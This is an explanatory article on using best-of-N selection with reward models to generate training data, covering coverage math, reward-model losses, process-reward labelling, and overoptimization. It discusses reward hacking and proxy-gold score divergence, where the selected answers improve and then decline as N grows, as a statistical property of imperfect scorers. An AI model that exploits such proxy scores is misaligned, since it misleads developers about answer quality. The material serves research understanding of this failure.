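# Best-of-N selection with a reward model as a source of training data, and its dependence on reward model quality

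## What is best-of-N selection, and how does it produce training data?

Best-of-N selection is a way to get a better answer from a language model. The model writes N answers to the same question, a second model scores each one, and the procedure returns the answer with the highest score. Developers use it both to answer users and to build training data for the model's next version. In training data, the highest-scoring answer becomes an example for the model to imitate, often without a person or answer key confirming that it is right.

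The policy is the language model that writes the answers and later trains on some of them. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) treats the question as the situation and the whole answer as the action. Each of the N answers is called a candidate, and the model that scores them is the reward model. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) defines a reward model as a function from a question and an answer to a number, where a higher number means a better answer to that question. A real reward model is a trained network that meets this definition only some of the time.

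### The selection loop

Best-of-N selection used for training is often called rejection sampling, an older term from statistics. There, it means drawing from a distribution that is easy to sample and discarding the draws that fail a test, because the desired distribution is hard to sample. In Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the easy distribution is the current policy, the desired one is "high-quality completions", and the test is the reward model.

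1. Choose a set of questions.
2. Have the policy write N candidates for each question, with some randomness in the sampling so that the candidates differ.
3. Score every candidate with the reward model.
4. Keep the highest-scoring candidate for each question and discard the others.
5. Add the question and that candidate to a training set.
6. Fine-tune the policy on the set, just as one would on answers written by people.
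7. Go back to step 2 with the new policy.

In a common variant of step 4, the developer pools all the candidates and keeps the highest-scoring ones overall. Lambert gives an example with five questions and four candidates each. Picking the best candidate per question keeps one answer to each, while picking the top five overall keeps two answers to the third question and none to the fifth, whose best candidate scored only 0.6. Pooling relies on a 0.6 meaning the same thing on every question. Jacobson and colleagues point out that this doesn't hold for reward models trained on human preferences, because that training determines only how answers to the same question compare. Standard best-of-N selection needs only that comparison, since it picks the best answer to each question separately.

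Steps 6 and 7 turn a search procedure into a training method. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes the fine-tuning as amortisation, because the developer runs the search once, during training, and the new weights then produce high-scoring answers with less searching. In the iterated form, each round trains the model to imitate the best-of-N choices of the previous round's model, so the selection pressure compounds.

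Developers vary the details. The pipeline in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a technical report on a vision-language model for physical-world agents, draws four candidates per question. It keeps those whose final answer matches the known answer in an automatic check and whose reasoning satisfies a language-model critic. It then uses them to train a clean pre-training checkpoint rather than the model that wrote them. Only the check on the reasoning depends on a model's judgement in this pipeline, but without known answers the whole selection would.

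### One question, four candidates

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, N is 4, and the policy and reward model produce the following.

| Candidate | Final answer | Reward-model score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 408 | 1.2 | Yes |
| 2 | 398 | 1.9 | No |
| 3 | 408 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 4 | 418 | −0.3 | No |

The correct product is 408, and two of the four candidates reach it, so a random choice would be right half the time. The reward model gives its highest score to a candidate that answers 398, so the loop discards both correct solutions and stores the question with the working that leads to 398. Nothing in the stored example marks this working as wrong, so fine-tuning makes it more probable, just as it would a correct solution.

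The reward model ranked both correct candidates above 418, as it should have, but this didn't affect the selection, which uses only the top-ranked candidate. The result would have been the same if 398 had scored 1.21.

Training targets like these are called pseudo-labels because a model chose them and no person or answer key confirmed them. Self-training is the broader practice of training a model on its own outputs after an automatic step has filtered, ranked or labelled them.

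### Choosing an answer and choosing a lesson

If the same four candidates had come up while the policy was answering a user, the user would have received 398, but the error would have affected only that answer. Lambert stresses that best-of-N at answering time does not change the underlying model. In training, however, the selected answer changes the policy's weights, which can change its answers to other questions and changes the candidates it generates in the next round. A policy that has learned to write 398 will generate it more often, and the reward model already scores that answer too highly.

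Using best-of-N at answering time means generating N candidates for every question for as long as the system runs, whereas a model trained on the selected candidates may need to generate only one. This potential saving in computation is much of the appeal of using best-of-N for training.

Lambert suggests training a second copy of the policy on candidates drawn at random from the same pool, as a control. If the copy trained on the reward model's picks does no better than this control, the scores (or the candidates) carried no useful signal on those questions. The control is needed because fine-tuning a model on its own answers can change its test results for reasons unrelated to which answers were best.

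Best-of-N selection was used to choose answers before it was used to produce training data. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a reward model on people's comparisons of summaries. They then used best-of-N to compare the quality gained by selecting on its scores with that gained by selecting on ROUGE, an older measure based on word overlap. Quality stopped improving sooner, and at a lower level, with ROUGE. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, had a policy write 100 solutions to each grade-school problem and returned the one that a "verifier" (now called a reward model) rated most likely to be correct. A 6-billion-parameter model using this method slightly beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model, a gain they estimated as equivalent to a roughly thirtyfold increase in model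 size. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, selected from 4, 16 or 64 answers written by a system that browsed the web. People preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its unselected answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning against the same reward model. None of these three experiments trained the policy on the selected outputs. Later pipelines added that step, and Lambert calls the resulting method one of the most widely used and least documented in the field.

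### Pass@1 and coverage

How good could the picks be? Two quantities fix the range. Pass@1, written p, is the chance that a single candidate is correct. Coverage is the chance that at least one of the N is. A candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p, so N independent candidates are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, and

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If a policy answers correctly with probability p = 0.1 and generates N = 16 candidates, the chance that every candidate is wrong is 0.9^16, or about 0.185. Coverage, the chance that at least one is correct, is therefore about 0.815.

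Somebody then has to find it. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, separate the two halves of the task. Let A(k) be the chance that the selector picks a correct candidate when k of the N are correct. The chance that best-of-N returns a correct answer is then

S = Σ C(N, k) p^k (1 − p)^(N − k) A(k), summed over k from 0 to N.

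The factors before A(k) give the probability of drawing exactly k correct candidates, which depends on the policy. A(k) depends on the selector. A perfect selector has A(k) = 1 whenever k is at least 1, and the sum equals the coverage formula. A random selector has A(k) = k/N, and the sum equals p. The same pools of sixteen candidates can therefore yield training targets that are right 81.5% of the time with a perfect selector or 10% of the time with a random one. A useful reward model gives an accuracy between these two, while one that tends to score wrong answers above right ones can give an accuracy below 10%.

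In practice, coverage can be far higher than the accuracy of the selected answers. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Between 100 and 10,000 candidates, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. Over the same range, when a majority vote or a reward model chose the answer, accuracy improved at most from 40.50% to 41.41%. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults where test suites check the fixes, a different model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250. All of that gain was usable because the tests identified the working fixes. The models in that study are weak by 2026 standards, but *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) still describes selection quality as a frequent limit on parallel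 sampling, except in domains with automatic verifiers.

The coverage formula applies to one question at a time, and using an average p gives misleading results. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines what happens when p varies from problem to problem. Suppose the policy has p = 0.2 for half the questions on a test and p = 0 for the rest. Its average pass@1 is 0.1, as before, but coverage at N = 16 is about 49%, not the 81.5% that the formula gives for p = 0.1. More candidates cannot help with questions the policy never gets right, and every pick on those questions is a wrong pseudo-label unless the loop can decline to choose.

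Coverage is also a lenient measure on mathematics because Brown and colleagues count a candidate as correct if its final answer matches. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. This may not matter to a user who wants only the number, but a policy that trains on the full solution also learns the flawed reasoning.

### Why use a reward model at all

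Where an answer key, a test suite or a proof checker exists, a developer can use it to choose among the candidates. Reward models are useful for questions that have none of these, such as how to summarize a text well. Stiennon and colleagues used human comparisons for summaries because they thought quality was hard to measure without human judgement. Liu and colleagues observe that even a person who cannot easily write an ideal answer can often say which of two is better. A few thousand such judgements can train a model to score any number of new answers.

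Other questions have a right answer, but finding it costs money. Kato, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels*, point to law, medicine and education, where textbooks and public forums supply many questions but confirming each answer takes an expert's time. To test whether a learned checker could reduce the need for labelled answers, they had a small model (Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters) attempt 200 mathematics questions with known answers, then trained a second copy of the model to tell the correct attempts from the incorrect ones. The first copy then attempted 100,000 questions without using any answers, and they kept the 2,911 solutions that the checker rated correct with the most confidence. Fine-tuning on the 200 labelled examples alone gave 26.6% accuracy. Adding the 2,911 solutions raised it to 30.1%, close to the 30.6% from 3,000 labelled examples.

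This was filtering, not strictly best-of-N, because the checker accepted or rejected each solution without ranking it against others. The test set had only 500 questions, so each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points and the gain is only suggestive. Still, the result shows the economic case clearly, since 200 labels appeared to give about the same performance as 3,000.

Best-of-N selection assumes that judging a solution is easier than writing one, as Kato and colleagues and Cobbe and colleagues both state explicitly. Early evidence only partly supports this assumption. Cobbe and colleagues found that a large policy with a small verifier did much better than a small policy with a large verifier, and they suspected that the verifier was often relying on "relatively coarse heuristics" instead of checking the solution thoroughly. Such heuristics can improve average results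 while still ranking an incorrect solution first.

Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, the score the loop optimises, from the gold reward, the quality that score is meant to measure. In the multiplication example, candidate 2 has the highest proxy reward of the four, 1.9, but its gold reward is low because its answer is wrong. Most published measurements of this gap come from open models of up to about 32 billion parameters working on mathematics and code, because researchers in those areas can hide the answer key from the loop and then use it to count the mistakes. A developer who uses a reward model because no answer key exists has to estimate the error rate from other questions or pay experts to check a sample.

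## How does a reward model score a candidate answer?

Developers usually make a reward model by taking a trained language model, often a copy of the one that will become the policy, and training it to output a score instead of text. Depending on the training examples, the score may estimate how likely a person is to prefer the answer, how likely the final answer is to be correct, or how likely each step is to be sound. A generative reward model writes an assessment of the answer before giving its score.

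### Scores learned from preferences

An outcome reward model gives one score to a complete answer. Lambert's RLHF Book describes the usual way to train one for preference tuning. For each question x, the data contain an answer y_c that a person chose and an answer y_r that the person rejected. The network reads the question together with one answer, and a small added layer converts its internal state at the last token into a single number, r(x, y). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula for paired comparisons, then turns two scores into a probability:

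P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

In the multiplication example, the candidate answering 398 scored 1.9, and the best-scoring correct candidate, answering 408, scored 1.2. The difference is 0.7, and σ(0.7) is about 0.67, so the reward model predicts that a judge would prefer the wrong answer about two times in three.

Training minimises the pairwise logistic loss, averaged over all the comparisons in the data:

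L = −log σ(r_c − r_r).

If the data labeled 408 as the chosen answer in this pair, the loss would be −log 0.33, or about 1.10. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 0.40. Lowering the loss means raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.9 and 6.2, but the difference is still 0.7, so the probability and the loss don't change. The same is true for any constant c, since (r₁ + c) − (r₂ + c) = r₁ − r₂, and c can differ from question to question. The loss therefore doesn't put scores for different questions on a common scale. This makes it risky to pool candidates from different questions with this kind of reward model, and a rule such as "keep every answer that scores above 1.5" has no clear meaning.

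The loss also ignores how much better the chosen answer was. Meta subtracted a margin from the score difference in Llama 2 to account for this, then dropped the margin in Llama 3 because the benefit shrank with scale. Lambert adds that the preferences need not come from people. A developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem and use the same loss, but the scores still have no fixed zero.

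### Scores learned from right and wrong answers

If the training questions have an answer key, the developer can label each solution separately. The policy writes many solutions, and a program sets z = 1 if the final answer matches the key and z = 0 if it doesn't. The reward model outputs a probability p that the solution is correct, and training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

L = −[z log p + (1 − z) log(1 − p)].

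If the model gives a solution a probability p = 0.9 of being correct, that solution adds 0.11 to the loss if it is correct and 2.30 if it is wrong. Lambert uses the term "outcome reward model" only for this kind of model. The developer needs an answer key only for training and can then use the model on questions without one. A p of 0.9 is meant to have the same meaning on every question, so scores can be compared across questions to the extent that the estimates are accurate.

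In the usual design, which goes back to Cobbe and colleagues, the model makes a prediction after every token of the solution. Every token has the same target, so even the correct opening steps of a failed solution are labeled 0. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used only the prediction at the final token to score a solution.

Checking only the final answer produces false positives, because a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning is labeled correct. To measure the effect, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical solutions with different labels. One set of labels came from checking the final answer, and another came from a large reward model that checked each step and passed a solution only if every step looked correct. The models trained on the second set were noticeably better at selecting solutions, which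 Lightman and colleagues attributed to the false positives in the first.

### Scores for each step

A process reward model reads the question and the solution up to step i and outputs a probability p_i that the step is correct. Its loss is the same cross-entropy, summed over the K labelled steps:

L = −Σ [z_i log p_i + (1 − z_i) log(1 − p_i)], for i from 1 to K.

Many versions have no added scoring layer and instead take p_i from the probability the network gives a particular token after each step, such as "Yes" rather than "No". *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) calls this type of model "generative", although the model writes no assessment.

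The main difficulty is getting the labels z_i. Lightman and colleagues hired people to mark each step of solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, with neutral for steps that were valid but misleading or unhelpful. The labellers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, and for most of the data they stopped at the first negative step. A solution that first goes wrong at step 3 therefore yields only the labels 1, 1, 0. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. To qualify, labellers had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of a set of test questions, so even these handmade labels may contain errors.

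Human labels are expensive, so Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with Monte Carlo labels, which estimate a step's quality by random sampling. A second model, the completer, takes the question and the solution up to step i and writes N different endings. A program then checks each ending's final answer against the correct answer. The soft label for step i is K/N, where K is the number of endings that are right. The hard label is 1 if at least one ending is right and 0 otherwise. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses the same two definitions.

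This takes a lot of computation because a ten-step solution with eight endings per step needs 80 endings. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a shortcut from an earlier system, OmegaPRM. The program tests a middle step, then looks for the first error later in the solution if any endings succeed, or earlier if none do. Four tests are enough for ten steps. The program then marks every step before the first error as correct and the rest as incorrect.

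Monte Carlo labelling can give a wrong step a good label. Suppose the candidate that answered 398 reasoned as follows.

1. 17 × 24 = 17 × 20 + 17 × 4.
2. 17 × 20 = 340.
3. 17 × 4 = 58.
4. 340 + 58 = 398.

Step 3 gives 17 × 4 as 58, but the correct product is 68. The completer writes eight endings from that step. In seven, it adds 340 and 58, but in the other it redoes the multiplication, gets 68 and reaches the correct answer, 408. The soft label is therefore 1/8. The hard label is 1 because at least one ending is correct, so step 3 counts as correct in the training data.

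A wrong step is more likely to get a hard label of 1 when more endings are sampled. If each of N endings has a chance q of repairing the error, the probability is 1 − (1 − q)^N, the same formula as for coverage. With q = 0.1, that is 34% for four endings and 57% for eight. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 steps by hand. Hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time with four endings, then became less accurate as N grew.

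The opposite error occurs when the completer is too weak to finish from a correct step, so every ending fails and the step gets a 0. *SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from four open completers with human labels on 3,400 solutions. Labels that placed the first error too early tended to be on questions the completer could rarely solve. With the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, labels that placed the first error too late tended to be on questions the model usually solved, because it could reach the right answer even after a wrong step. Wang and colleagues found that larger completers give better labels overall, but greater skill doesn't stop a completer from placing the first error too late.

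Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, argue that Monte Carlo estimation measures the chance of eventual success from a given step, whereas a process reward model should judge whether that step is correct. They trained models on different labels and tested how well each found the first error in a solution, scoring it by the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels scored 40.1, and the one trained on a language-model judge's labels for the same 860,000 solutions scored 46.5. The model trained on PRM800K's human labels scored 56.5 with less than a third as many examples, although the solutions being labelled were also different.

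### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N selection needs one number per candidate, so the developer has to combine the step scores. Taking the minimum rates a solution by its weakest step. Multiplying the scores estimates the chance that every step is correct, if each p_i is the chance that step i is correct given that the earlier ones are. Using the last step's score takes the final prediction as a judgment of the whole solution. These invented scores for three of the multiplication candidates show how much the choice can matter.

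| Final answer | Step scores | Minimum | Product | Last step | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 398 (wrong) | 0.95, 0.95, 0.60, 0.95 | 0.60 | **0.51** | 0.95 | **0.86** |
| 408 (correct) | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | **0.80** | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 418 (wrong) | 0.90, 0.30, 0.60, 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.16 | **0.98** | 0.70 |

The minimum selects 408, the product and the mean select 398, and the last step selects 418. The same step scores could therefore put any of three solutions in the training set, depending on the rule. Other step scores would favour other rules. The product also penalises length, because ten steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.60, while four steps at 0.90 multiply to 0.66.

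The method of combining step scores into one score can make little difference. Lightman and colleagues tried the product and the minimum, each with neutral steps counted as good and as bad. Accuracy on 500 problems ranged from 77.4% to 78.2%, a gap of four problems. They chose the product, while Wang and colleagues used the minimum. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) got the best results from the mean when filtering training data. Its explanation is that one badly scored step affects the mean less than the minimum, and that the mean, unlike the sum, doesn't favour long solutions.

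The choice matters less if a process reward model behaves like an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that in existing process reward models, a large share of the minimum scores fell on the final-answer step. In those cases the minimum equals the last-step score, and the earlier steps don't determine it.

### Scores written out in words

A generative reward model reads the question, one or more candidates and instructions, then writes an assessment from which a program extracts the scores. The simplest version is a general language model prompted to act as a judge. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained a specialised one, DeepSeek-GRM-27B, from the open model Gemma-2-27B. The trained model writes principles for judging the particular question, critiques each candidate against them, then gives each candidate a whole-number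 score from 1 to 10. Without the principles, its average score on four reward-model benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5.

Training has two stages. In the first, existing models write several critiques for each question where the data already show which answer is best. The developers discard critiques that reach the wrong verdict, along with questions on which every critique is right, and fine-tune the reward model on the rest. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer highest and −1 otherwise. For a single answer, the score must match its label. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a bad argument for the right answer also receives +1. When the developers revealed the right answer to the model to get more usable critiques, some of the critiques took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

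Repeated sampling is useful with a generative reward model because it can write a different critique, with different scores, each time it reads the same answer. An ordinary scalar reward model gives the same number every time. Liu, Wang and colleagues sampled multiple critiques, shuffling the candidates each time to avoid favouring a position, and added up the scores. A single critique scores each candidate from 1 to 10, so ties are common, but the sum over 32 critiques can range from 32 to 320. They also trained a separate scalar model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a critique had reached the right verdict, and summed the scores from only the half of the critiques it rated highest.

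The average rose from 67.9 with one sampled critique to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Filtering the 32 with the meta reward model raised it to 72.8, above the 71.3 reported for GPT-4o. Summing cancels mistakes that vary from one critique to the next, but not mistakes that most critiques share, however many are sampled.

DeepSeek-GRM's results were weaker on questions with checkable answers, the part of the tests closest to choosing training data for reasoning. It scored 63.2 on these even with 32 filtered critiques, while a plain Bradley–Terry model trained from the same base scored 66.7 in a single pass. Lambert also notes that generative models tend to trail trained reward models on reward-model tests. In the DeepSeek experiments, the generative models had the advantage of performing more evenly across kinds of question than the scalar models, which did well on some and poorly on others.

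### What open reward models use in 2026

These losses were all in use by 2023, and recent open models still build on them. According to Lambert, most preference tuning still relies on Bradley–Terry models, and no proposed change to the loss has become standard. Process reward models have changed more, mainly in where their labels come from and what they learn to predict.

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, kept a solution for training only if Monte Carlo labelling and a language-model judge agreed on where the first error was. Only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions passed, but training on these worked about as well as training on all of them with the judge's labels. Their Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models were still a standard point of comparison in late 2026.

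In *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) keep Monte Carlo labels but treat each as an estimate from a small sample. If the true chance of success from a step is 0.5, the fraction of 16 endings that succeed has a standard deviation of 0.125, so labels of 0.4 and 0.6 may describe equally good steps. Their model predicts a distribution over the chance of success. The mean is the step's score, and a second number indicates how reliable that score is. The loss measures how well the distribution fits the number of sampled endings that succeeded. They ranked candidates by mean step score, with a penalty for uncertain steps. Averaged over four visual mathematics tests, this raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points compared with a standard process reward model choosing from the same 16 candidates.

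Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, combine a fifth of PRM800K with a larger set of solutions labelled only as right or wrong overall. For each step their model predicts a break probability a, that the step spoils sound reasoning, and a repair probability b, that it fixes an earlier error. The probability v that the reasoning is currently sound is then

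v_new = v_old (1 − a) + (1 − v_old) b.

If v is 0.9 and the next step has a = 0.7 and b = 0, v falls to 0.27. If the following step corrects the mistake, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.8, v recovers to 0.84. The minimum and the product would both still have lowered the solution's score for the corrected mistake. When used to guide a search over partial solutions, the model did 5.6% better on average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. These are small models, mostly with 4 to 14 billion parameters, tested mainly on mathematics. Companies with closed models publish far less about their reward models.

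### Where errors enter

Noisy labels limit how accurate the scores can be. Cross-entropy is lowest when the score equals the share of positive labels among examples the model cannot distinguish. If 30% of the steps with a certain kind of mistake are labelled "correct", the score that minimises cross-entropy for those steps is 0.3, however much data the developer collects in the same way.

Replacing Monte Carlo labels with a judge or a formal checker changes the kind of noise in the labels. *PRO-Step* (2026), on models that search for documents before answering, used a 32-billion-parameter language model to label steps. The researchers' own labels for 50 solutions agreed with it 84% of the time. The labeling model's agreement with a stronger language model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for final answers but only 0.12 for reasoning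 steps. *PRO-Step* attributes the low agreement on reasoning steps to the vague question being judged, whether a step added useful new information.

*LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In one of its examples, a step uses the fact that x − y divides x^m − y^m. The formal translation refers to the library theorem in a form that the installed version doesn't accept, so the check fails and the sound step is labeled "incorrect". The definition of an error also varies. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench, a widely used test with human labels, counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity.

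Imbalanced labels are another source of error. Lightman and colleagues mostly gave their labellers solutions that the current reward model had rated highly but that reached a wrong answer. Only 14.2% of the labelled solutions in their dataset, PRM800K, reach the correct answer, yet 73.1% of the steps are correct, because a failed solution usually has several good steps before its first bad one. A model that labelled every step correct would match nearly three-quarters of the labels and be useless for selection. Their large reward model was biased towards positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the model gave it more than a 20% probability of being negative. Still, they estimated that their selection strategy made each label about 2.6 times as useful as labelling random solutions.

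Finally, the training answers may not resemble those the policy now writes. PRM800K's solutions came from a model fine-tuned from GPT-4. When Wang and colleagues scored solutions from Llama models, a reward model trained on their own automatic labels beat one trained on PRM800K. They credited both the closer match and four times as much data, but their experiment doesn't separate the two. Gan and colleagues point out that PRM800K's labels stop at the first error, while current reasoning models often go back and correct their mistakes. A reward model trained only on those labels has no labelled examples of recovery to learn from.

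The mismatch grows as the policy trains. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that training moves the policy towards answers unlike any the reward model learned from, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Wang and colleagues likely saw this effect after improving a 7-billion-parameter policy by reinforcement learning against their reward model. Before this training, using the reward model to choose among 256 candidates beat taking the most common answer by 2.2 percentage points on 500 MATH problems. Afterwards, it was 1.2 points worse. On easier grade-school problems, its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. The policy had improved while the reward model stayed the same, which also happens in a best-of-N training loop when the developer updates only the policy between rounds.

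## Why can drawing more candidates lead to worse choices?

A reward model's score is the answer's quality plus an error. The highest-scoring of N candidates is likely to be good, but its error is also likely to be large and positive. Drawing more candidates makes large errors more likely to appear, so the winning score overstates the winner's quality by more.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. The gold reward X follows a normal distribution, and the proxy reward adds an independent normal error Z. A candidate whose score is t above average then has an expected gold reward of

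t × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

above average. Suppose both variances are 1. The best score among 16 candidates is on average 2.5 above the mean, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. With 1,000 candidates it is about 4.6 above, again split evenly. The overestimate has nearly doubled, but so has the quality. Errors of this kind make the chosen answer disappointing without ever making a larger N worse than a smaller one.

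Gao and colleagues did see quality fall as N grew, so at least one assumption of this simple case must be false for real reward models. One likely false assumption is that errors are distributed the same way for good and bad answers.

### The best wrong answer against the best right one

For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano and colleagues divide the N candidates into about pN correct ones and about (1 − p)N wrong ones. M_c is the highest score among the correct candidates, and M_w is the highest among the wrong ones. Best-of-N returns a correct answer exactly when M_c is greater than M_w. Both maxima rise as N grows, and accuracy depends on which rises faster.

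With two candidates, the chance that both are correct is p², and the chance of one of each is 2p(1 − p). In the mixed case the reward model picks the correct one with probability A, its pairwise accuracy. The change in accuracy from one candidate to two is therefore

p² + 2p(1 − p)A − p = p(1 − p)(2A − 1),

which is positive whenever A is above one half. With very many candidates, pairwise accuracy no longer matters. Only the upper tails of the two score distributions do, meaning how often each kind of answer gets an extremely high score. If the correct answers have the stronger tail, accuracy approaches 1, and if the wrong answers do, it approaches 0. It can settle in between only when the tails match closely, which Yano and colleagues expect to be very rare. The start and the limit can combine in four ways.

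| From N = 1 to N = 2 | As N grows without limit | Accuracy curve | Condition for normally distributed scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Approaches 1 | Keeps improving | Correct answers have the higher mean and the larger spread |
| Falls | Approaches 1 | Dips, then recovers | Correct answers have the lower mean and the larger spread |
| Rises | Approaches 0 | Improves, then declines | Correct answers have the higher mean and the smaller spread |
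| Falls | Approaches 0 | Keeps declining | Correct answers have the lower mean and the smaller spread |

In reward hacking, the quality of the chosen responses improves as N grows, then declines. This is the dangerous pattern in practice because a test at small N shows only the improvement.

### The normal case worked through

The highest of m draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ√(2 log m), using natural logarithms. The mean gives a fixed head start and the standard deviation sets the rate of growth, so a larger spread eventually overcomes any head start. Setting the two maxima equal, and ignoring the difference between pN, (1 − p)N and N, gives Yano and colleagues' turnover formula:

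N* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)² ).

Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean 1 and standard deviation 1.0, while those of wrong answers have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.3. The reward model then prefers the correct answer in about 73% of mixed pairs, and the turnover N* is exp(1/0.18), or about 259. Doubling the gap between the means to 2 raises N* to about 4.5 billion, far beyond any practical budget. Keeping the original gap but narrowing the wrong answers' standard deviation to 1.1 raises it to about 5 × 10²¹. A small error in measuring either standard deviation can therefore change N* by many orders of magnitude.

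The formula is a leading-order estimate that ignores p, the share of candidates that are correct. If half are correct, using pN and (1 − p)N in the calculation moves the crossing from N = 259 to about 517. If only a tenth are correct, the two approximate maxima never cross, because there are so many wrong answers that their best score is higher from the start.

The formula gives the N at which the best wrong score reaches the best correct score. This can be far from the N at which accuracy peaks, although Yano and colleagues found that the two agreed well in their simulations. In the example with half the candidates correct, numerical integration gives an accuracy of 50% at N = 1, 61% at N = 2 and a peak of about 71% near N = 16. Accuracy then falls to about 64% by N = 259 and returns to 50%, the same as a random pick, somewhere between 3,000 and 4,000 candidates.

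Accuracy peaks early because the highest scores are weaker evidence of correctness than moderately high ones. A correct answer is 2.7 times as likely as a wrong one to score 2.45, which is the highest ratio at any score. Above 2.45 the ratio falls, and past 4.65 it drops below 1, so a candidate with such a high score is less likely to be correct than one picked at random. Once N is large enough that the winning score is usually above 2.45, extra candidates mostly replace the winner with one that is less likely to be correct. The ratio's maximum also limits accuracy for weaker policies. With p = 0.1, best-of-N in this example cannot exceed 23% accuracy at any N, although coverage approaches 100%.

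Even when correct answers have the stronger tail, the failure rate can fall slowly as N grows. With a perfect selector, doubling N squares the failure rate, but Yano and colleagues show that with normally distributed scores it shrinks roughly as a power of N. If the means are equal and the standard deviations are 1.3 for correct answers and 1.0 for wrong ones, the exponent is about −0.69 for large N, apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling N then removes a little over a third of the failures.

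### The contest in real scores

To see which pattern real reward models follow, Yano and colleagues used the pools of answers that Brown and colleagues collected for *Large Language Monkeys*. The pools contain 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a generating model and a problem in mathematics, formal proofs or programming. Yano's team scored every answer with six open reward models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, chosen from the top of a public ranking. For each N, they drew N answers from the pool, picked the highest-scoring one and repeated this 1,000 times.

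Correct answers had the higher mean score in 89% of cases, but wrong answers often had the larger score variance with five of the six reward models. When scores are normally distributed, this combination makes accuracy rise and then fall as more candidates are drawn. Best-of-N accuracy often improved more slowly than coverage, levelled off or fell. The decline was especially common with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B.

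A larger variance is only indirect evidence about the tails, because variance depends mainly on ordinary scores, while best-of-N at large N depends on the few highest. The theory also assumes that candidates are independent and that the reward model assigns continuous scores. A stronger policy than those that wrote these answers would also have a higher p and probably make different kinds of mistakes. The test does show that reward models people use often combine a good average ranking with a poor upper tail.

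### The corner of the ROC curve

Comparing two normal distributions assumes that the scores are normal. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, drop that assumption and calculate best-of-N accuracy from the reward model's ROC curve. Suppose we accept every answer that scores above a threshold. The true-positive rate T is the share of correct answers accepted, and the false-positive rate F is the share of wrong answers accepted. Lowering the threshold raises both from 0 to 1, and the ROC curve plots T against F.

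Take a wrong candidate whose score is such that a share F of wrong answers score higher. Another randomly drawn candidate scores lower than this one with probability

ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F)).

The wrong candidate wins if all N − 1 others score lower. Each of the N candidates is wrong with probability 1 − p, and F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 for a wrong candidate, so

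accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(N − 1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1.

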